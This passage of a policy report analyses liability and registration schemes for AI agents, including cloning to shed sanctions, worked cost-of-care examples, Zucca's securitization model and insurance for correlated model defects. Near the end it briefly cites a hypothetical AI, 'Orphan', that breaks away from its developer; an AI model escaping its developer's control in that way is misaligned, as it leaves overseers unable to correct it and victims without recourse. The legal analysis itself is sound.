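They also describe Kevin Werbach's plan for three levels of registration. At the lowest level, an agent receives only a unique identifier. The middle level records its function, deployer and permissions, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. At the highest level, the deployer must also post a bond, so a victim could both identify the deployer and claim money from the bond.

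### Shedding a bad record by cloning

Leibo and colleagues describe two kinds of register that would make it harder for an agent to escape a sanction by cloning itself. An individualist register treats each agent as a separate unit with a permanent identifier. The registrar checks the code and the identity of the human operator, if there is one, and may require a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. If an agent causes harm, the registrar penalises only that agent, and similar agents continue to work.

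Under this register, an agent counts as new if it starts from default settings, carries over no stored information and has its own keys. An operator could meet that test by deleting a sanctioned agent's memory and restarting the same weights. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that sanctioned operators might be allowed no new agents, or only agents on probation. This works if the registrar knows who the operator is, but a friend with a clean record could register the restarted agent instead.

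A relational register defines an agent by its relationships to other agents, for example as the assistant of a supervising agent and a colleague of two others. An agent inherits the reputation of whoever created it, so a clone of an agent with a bad record would start with that record. If an agent causes harm, its supervisor might also lose some of its powers, and colleagues that should have been watching it might go on probation.

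Shared penalties give agents and their operators a reason to watch one another, but also a reason to hide what they find. A supervisor that reports a harmful subagent may share the penalty, so the register's rules would have to treat prompt reporting leniently. In the common-model case, an individualist register would provide for no action against the other 9,999 instances, even if they had the same fault. A relational register might allow the firm's other agents to be examined, but it would give no grounds for examining the remaining 1,999 firms unless its rules counted a shared model as a family tie.

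Leibo and colleagues think it is practical for model providers to enforce either register, because few organisations can afford to train large models. But once a developer has published a model's weights, a sanctioned agent can run on them without anyone's permission.

### Registered copies under AULA

Blycha and colleagues published the most detailed rules for copies in their November 2026 plan for an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Every agent would have an entry in a register, tied to an identified person or company, but would not become a legal person. Agents whose ownership was unclear could not be registered. The public entry would not show the owner's name, but the registrar would hold it and disclose it when the law required.

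Software called a legal interlock would check each important action against the owner's written rules before the agent took it. The interlock could allow the action, refuse it, refer it to a responsible human, or pass it to a central control system that has more information.

Blycha and colleagues call any agent that another agent creates a "replicant", whether it is an exact copy or a subagent with a different job. An agent and its replicants form a "collection". The owner decides in advance how many replicants an agent may create, which models and machines they may use, and whether they may create replicants of their own. Each replicant must have its own entry, listed under its creator's, from the moment it exists. A replicant can never have more authority than its creator. If the owner revokes an agent's authority, every replicant below that agent loses its authority.

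The rules also limit the collection as a whole, which would solve the problem of the copied $100 token. An owner could let each replicant spend $100 but cap the collection at $500, however many copies there were. No agent may approve a request from its own replicant, because the collection would then be supervising itself. If replicants send more requests than the responsible human can review, the interlock narrows their powers or stops further copying.

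Banks, airlines and other businesses that joined the scheme would refuse any agent without a valid entry in the register. Blycha and colleagues argue that an ownerless agent could therefore never enter the lawful economy, so nobody would have to work out who is responsible for it. This is too optimistic, because an owner can die after registering an agent. Victims could still use the register to find out whose estate to claim against, which they can't do today if the agent is anonymous.

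Blycha and colleagues accept that AULA could not stop a published model from copying itself onto machines outside the scheme. It would only limit what those copies could get from registered agents and participating businesses. The protection therefore grows with the share of agents that are registered, and Blycha and colleagues want registration to be compulsory before unregistered agents become common. They have not measured how much harm the scheme would prevent and propose simulations to find out.

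### What each scheme does with a fork

The table applies the schemes to three kinds of copying. Where a scheme has no explicit rule, the answer is an inference from how the scheme works.

| Scheme | A firm retrains its own agent | A stranger retrains a public copy | A sanctioned operator starts a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | May keep its identifier | Has a new identifier or none | Looks new unless the issuer checks the operator |
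| A-corp | The same A-corp is still liable | No link to the original A-corp | A new A-corp does not owe the old one's debts, but its owner is on record |
| Individualist register | Continues if it keeps its memory or keys | Counts as new | May face a ban or probation |
| Relational register | Keeps its record and relationships | Unclear whether it inherits anything | Inherits the bad record |
| AULA | Keeps its entry if the owner approved the change | Needs an entry in the stranger's name | Loses its authority with the original if it is registered as a replicant |

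All the schemes except perhaps the relational register would not hold a student who downloads a public model responsible for a loss caused by a stranger's copy. They assign responsibility to the owner, account or company behind that copy, and the student has no connection to any of these. But they do little about a fault in the weights, because finding the owner behind one instance does not warn the other firms that use the same model.

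The version tag could help here, although it can't show which agent caused a harm. If every entry in the register included the model the agent was built on, a registrar could warn everyone who used a faulty model, including the makers of forks, without making any of them liable for the first loss. The registrar could warn only those fork makers who had declared the original model.

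## What each rule gives developers and deployers reason to do

A register can show who owns an agent, but an owner with little to lose still has little reason to prevent harm. To compare how strongly each rule encourages care, suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. If its deployer spends $30,000 a year on testing and monitoring, the chance falls to 0.2% and the average harm falls from $100,000 a year to $20,000. This care is worth taking because it prevents $80,000 of harm a year, more than it costs.

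### One agent under each rule

A deployer that must pay for every loss in full will take this care. But suppose the law or the deployer's limited assets cap what it can lose at K. Care makes the deployer 0.8 percentage points less likely to lose K, so it is worth 0.008K a year. That exceeds the $30,000 cost of care only if K exceeds $3.75 million. Below that figure, the deployer saves money by running the risk, and the victim bears most of that risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

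The table assumes that the payer loses the amount shown whenever the accident happens, and that a forfeited copy costs $100 to replace.

| Rule | Most the payer can lose | Yearly value of care to the payer | Does the payer spend $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $10 million | $80,000 | Yes |
| Claim against a ship | $5 million | $40,000 | Yes |
| Forfeiture of one copy | $100 | $0.80 | No |
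| Capped fund | $50,000 | $400 | No |
| Limited company | $100,000 | $800 | No |

A claim against a ship (see "How a ship can be sued: liability in rem") gives the owner reason to take care here because the ship is expensive, although the victim still recovers only half of the loss. If the ship were worth $3 million, taking care would be worth only $24,000 to the owner, so the owner would not do it.

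Forfeiting one copy of an agent (see "The deodand: forfeiting the object that caused a death") would give its developer almost no reason to prevent harm, while forfeiting every copy could lead the developer to spend too much on prevention. If the developer's secret weights are worth $100 million, for example, it would gain from spending up to $800,000 a year to prevent $80,000 of harm.

A fund like the slave's peculium (see "Roman law on harm and debts caused by slaves") encourages care only if it is large enough. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, by soniafpearson, considers making ownerless agents hold assets, as regulators make banks hold capital. These assets would also have to be large enough to encourage care. In the example, the agent would need more than $3.75 million and would have to adjust its conduct to avoid losing it.

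In a company with $100,000 (see "Companies run by AI: existing company law and new proposals"), limited liability reduces an $80,000 benefit to $800. Chesterman observes that owners who take risks at other people's expense are already a problem in company law, and expects similar protection for AI to make the problem worse.

Negligence law changes the calculation slightly, because a deployer that took reasonable care owes nothing. A careless deployer faces an average loss of 0.01K, while a careful one pays only the $30,000 cost of care. Taking care is therefore cheaper once K exceeds $3 million, instead of $3.75 million. But the rule has this effect only if a court can tell afterwards whether the deployer took care.

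A cap also affects whether a company has reason to run the agent at all. Without care, the agent causes an average of $100,000 of harm a year, but the company with $100,000 expects to lose only $1,000 a year. That company would profit from running an agent that earned $5,000 a year, even though the harm would be twenty times the earnings.

### A hundred copies

Now suppose a hundred such agents work for a hundred companies with $100,000 each. Their accidents are unrelated, perhaps because each comes from a different deployer's instructions. Taking care with all the agents costs $3 million a year and prevents an average of $8 million of harm. But each company would have to spend $30,000 on care to get a benefit of $800, so no company spends the money.

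If one firm ran all hundred agents with the same $10 million in total, it would take care. A single accident would bankrupt it, and care would lower the chance of at least one accident in a year from about 63% to about 18%. That reduction is worth about $4.5 million a year to the firm.

This advantage disappears if all hundred agents share a defect. They then fail together, with the same 1% chance in any year, and cause $1 billion of harm. Care still costs $3 million and prevents $8 million of harm on average. But the firm can lose its $10 million only once, so cutting the chance from 1% to 0.2% saves it only $80,000 on average.

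| Who runs the hundred agents | Value of care if accidents are unrelated | Value of care with a common defect |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred companies with $100,000 each | $80,000 in all | $80,000 in all |
| One firm with $10 million | About $4.5 million | $80,000 |

Spending $3 million on care against this defect would make sense only for someone who stood to lose more than $375 million. Few deployers have that much, though the largest developers do. A developer may also be able to repair the weights once for far less than a hundred deployers would spend on separate checks. If the repair cost $300,000, a developer with $37.5 million at stake would have enough reason to make it.

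### Zucca's model of liability for AI entities

*Personhood for AI Entities*, a November 2026 paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, analyses both splitting and common defects (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). It treats legal personhood as a grant of limited liability and a separate pool of assets. Zucca uses a model to work out when that grant is compatible with efficient care, which roughly means spending on safety as long as each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of harm.

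AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business into many companies with little money in each. Zucca finds that capital requirements for each company then have little effect, and that companies with even a few agents each keep most of the liability shield. Similarly, in the worked example, a company with ten agents and $1 million would gain only about $76,000 a year from care that costs $300,000. A flat minimum of $4 million per company would make that care worth its cost, but it would also shut out small operators whose agents could never do $10 million of damage.

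Zucca argues that when many entities run on the same model, the developer's incentive matters most. Deployers could in principle pass their own incentive on to the developer by paying more for a safer model. If a hundred deployers with full liability would each pay up to $80,000 extra a year for a model with the lower risk, they would pay up to $8 million in total, and the developer would profit from spending $3 million to build one. A hundred companies with $100,000 each would pay at most $80,000 in total, far less than the developer would have to spend. According to Zucca, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause under current rules.

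Zucca compares the arrangement to securitization, in which a bank makes loans, bundles them and sells investors the right to the repayments. Investors with junior claims take the first losses, and those with senior claims lose money only when losses are very large. A bank that sells all its loans has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. Here the developer is the bank, and the victims hold the senior claims because they bear whatever the deployers can't pay. But unlike investors, who can demand a higher return for a risky claim, victims never agreed to the risk and can't put a price on it.

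Securitization rules require the bank, or another party to the deal, to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca concludes that a developer would need to keep nearly all of the loss that deployers can't pay. In the worked example, the hundred companies can pay $10 million of the $1 billion loss, which leaves $990 million unpaid. If the developer were responsible for 5% of that, taking care would cost it $3 million and save it only about $396,000 a year. It would need to be responsible for about 38% before care saved it more than it cost.

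In the worked example, it is enough for the developer to bear 38% of the harm because the example offers a single level of care. A real developer can always spend a little more on safety, and one that bears 38% of the harm will stop when the next dollar would still prevent $2.60 of harm. If outsiders can't observe the developer's safety work, Zucca would make it bear the full harm, including the part deployers can pay, presumably because deployers won't pay extra for safety they can't see.

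Zucca also finds that rules that set capital by the chance of insolvency can give a company little financial reason to make a rare failure rarer. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving each year. Suppose a shared failure has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, and care would reduce this to 0.08%. Both figures are below 0.5%, so the rule would require no capital for this failure either way, and taking care would save the company almost nothing. If the failure caused $1 billion of harm, that care would prevent $3.2 million of harm a year on average.

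Zucca proposes three remedies:

- Courts should add together the liability of all entities under common control.
- Developers should be liable for harm caused by defects in their models, and should hold capital to pay for it.
- Legislators should judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they keep companies solvent.

Adding liability together would work when one owner has split a business, because it recreates the single firm with $10 million. It would not help when a hundred unrelated owners have one agent each. Courts would also have to find out who controls each company, which has proved difficult with ships.

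Developer liability fits the shared defect better, but it would fail if the developer were itself a start-up with $20 million, so the capital requirement matters. Developer liability also depends on separating defects in the model from deployers' mistakes, because if the developer paid for both, deployers would have less reason to limit what their agents can do.

### Insuring losses that strike many customers at once

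Mandatory insurance can make even a poor company careful. Suppose the law required the company with $100,000 to insure the full $10 million. Leaving aside the insurer's costs, a fair premium would be $100,000 a year without care and $20,000 with it, so the company would gain from spending $30,000 on care. It would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it expects to lose only $1,000 a year without one.

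The insurer also has to be able to check how safe the agent is. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that when developers release a model only to selected partners, without independent testing, insurers may charge for their own uncertainty instead of the actual risk. Making the model safer would then not lower premiums for the developer's customers.

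Shared defects also raise premiums, even when the insurer knows the risk exactly. If a hundred careful deployers each have a 0.2% chance per year of a $10 million loss, claims average $2 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, $20 million covers the claims in all but about one year in 900. If a shared defect causes all the losses at once, average claims are the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion in the one year in 500 when that happens. If keeping that much money available costs 5% a year, the deployers' premiums have to cover $50 million of capital costs on top of $2 million of claims.

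According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon similarly told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a failure by a model's supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers.

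Much of this risk is already in policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind. Trout and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such "silent coverage". Insurers have started to remove this coverage. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses from ISO, which drafts policy wording for American insurers. With the broadest clause, a company's general liability policy excludes injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI. A lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses.

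Chubb, a large insurer, takes a narrower approach. It covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could hit many customers at once, according to Tom's Hardware. Trout and colleagues similarly advise insurers to offer clear cover for AI agents but, for now, to exclude failures of the underlying model's provider. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

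Buyers' representatives object to broad exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He said there had been very few claims so far. Allianz's *AI Risk* also describes claims as relatively calm, but adds that AI probably plays a part in many incidents where nobody can prove it. Insurers are therefore adding exclusions more because they fear losses than because of claims they have already paid.

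*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some products explicitly covered false outputs or declining performance, but none covered the combined losses from a model failure that hits many insurers' customers at once. The comparison relied mostly on public marketing and filings, so individual contracts may differ.

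Leung and colleagues also examine six ways to deal with these combined losses. Two are already available, since model providers can promise to cover certain claims and deployers can use more than one provider. Providers' promises remain narrow because no provider will accept unlimited liability for what every customer does. Splitting use equally between two models would halve the worst loss in the worked example to $500 million, but only if the models didn't share the defect. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, for example, might share one.

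The other four arrangements are insurance companies owned by their customers, pools of reinsurers, catastrophe bonds and government support. A catastrophe bond pays investors a high return, but they lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Nobody has agreed on what event should count for AI, because an outage at a provider may cause few insured losses and a subtle fault may cause many.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* suggests a layered scheme of government support modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. That American law combines private insurance for nuclear plants with a shared fund that all reactor operators pay into after a serious accident, and limits liability beyond that. A similar scheme for AI would help victims, but it would also cap what a developer can lose. If a developer paid the first $100 million and the government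 paid the rest, preventing the common defect would be worth $800,000 a year to the developer, far less than the $3 million cost. Developers would need another reason to take care, such as a fee that fell when their models passed safety tests.

Trout and colleagues raise another option, an insurance company owned by the developers themselves, which would preserve more of the incentive. Each member would help pay for the others' failures, so it would want the other members inspected. Insurance bought by deployers has no such effect on developers, because deployers don't control the model's training.

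### Developers compared with deployers

The table compares what the main rules encourage. Most of the answers are inferences from how each rule works.

| Rule | Who has reason to take care | Publishing weights | Keeping records | Splitting the business | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whichever of them a court could find careless | Risky if a careful developer would not have published | Helps careful firms and hurts careless ones | Attractive | Useful to firms with assets to protect |
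| Developer strictly liable for defects | Developer | Strongly discouraged | Developer wants proof of deployers' mistakes | Developer may release models through a poor subsidiary | Developer needs very large cover |
| Deployer liable in full | Deployer | Costs the developer nothing | Deployer wants proof of a defect, if it can then sue the developer | Attractive | Deployer needs cover, but common defects are hard to insure |
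| In rem claim | Whoever owns the valuable asset | Leaves no valuable weights to seize | Owner gains by hiding the asset | Spreads assets over many agents | An insurer's bond can free the asset |
| Forfeiture of one copy | Neither | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little to insure |
| Capped fund | Deployer, up to the size of the fund | Little effect | Needed to show which agents share the fund | Many small funds limit each claim | Can replace the fund |
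| AI-run limited company | Company's owner, up to the money put in | Little effect | Depends on the statute | Attractive unless the minimum capital is high | Optional in Delaware's draft |

Neither developers nor deployers are always better placed to prevent harm. In the forged-invoice case, the developer can correct a fault in the weights, but only the deployer can require a second signature on large payments. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would vary the rule by field, replacing lawsuits over some kinds of AI with a compensation scheme like the one for injured workers. For financial and legal AI, Logue thinks the developer or adviser may be able to avoid negligent mistakes at the lowest cost, and would make them strictly liable when the system fails to carry out an instruction properly.

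Compensation schemes can also weaken incentives, though less obviously than caps do. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) compares ordinary liability with immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices, and with funds that pay victims without proof of fault. Suppose a hundred deployers contribute equally to a fund that pays for every loss. If one of them takes care, the fund saves $80,000 a year, but that deployer's contribution falls by only $800, the same benefit it would have had as a company with $100,000. To preserve the incentive, contributions would have to depend on each deployer's precautions. Immunity removes the threat of damages, so any incentive has to come from the audits.

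The choice between holding the developer or the deployer liable matters most for open release. Suppose a developer publishes a model that a hundred strangers use, and the law makes it pay for any common defect. Even after spending $3 million a year on care, it would face average claims of $2 million a year. If the downloads bring in no revenue, it will keep the weights private, even if the public would have gained $20 million a year from them. The smaller developers that publish much of their work would be the first to stop or to publish through a subsidiary with no money.

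Liability based only on control, as in the Munich court's reasoning, would have the opposite effect and reward a developer for publishing a risky model. A negligence claim over the decision to publish avoids both results if a court can judge whether the developer tested the model properly beforehand.

*Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* raises a similar concern about incentives under a scheme in which a model gains legal personhood as it becomes more autonomous. If a less autonomous model told someone how to disable the local power grid, its developer would be liable, but a more autonomous model could bear the liability itself. Developers would then have a reason to release the more autonomous model. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI called Orphan that breaks away from its developer, and suggests that strict liability could still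 make the developer pay, even if responsible programming would not have prevented the break. Liability can't make the programming safer in that case, but it can make the developer think harder about releasing the AI at all.

Records create conflicting incentives under almost every rule. A careful deployer wants logs that prove its care, while a careless one is better off if the logs disappear. Courts could change this by presuming that a deployer without adequate logs was careless. Insurers can also demand logs before they sell a policy, and Trout and colleagues point out that an exclusion for failures of the underlying model can't be enforced without them. But a deployer with that exclusion loses its cover if the logs show that the model was at fault, so it is better off if they show its own mistake, even though users of the other 9,999 instances need to know about a fault in the model.
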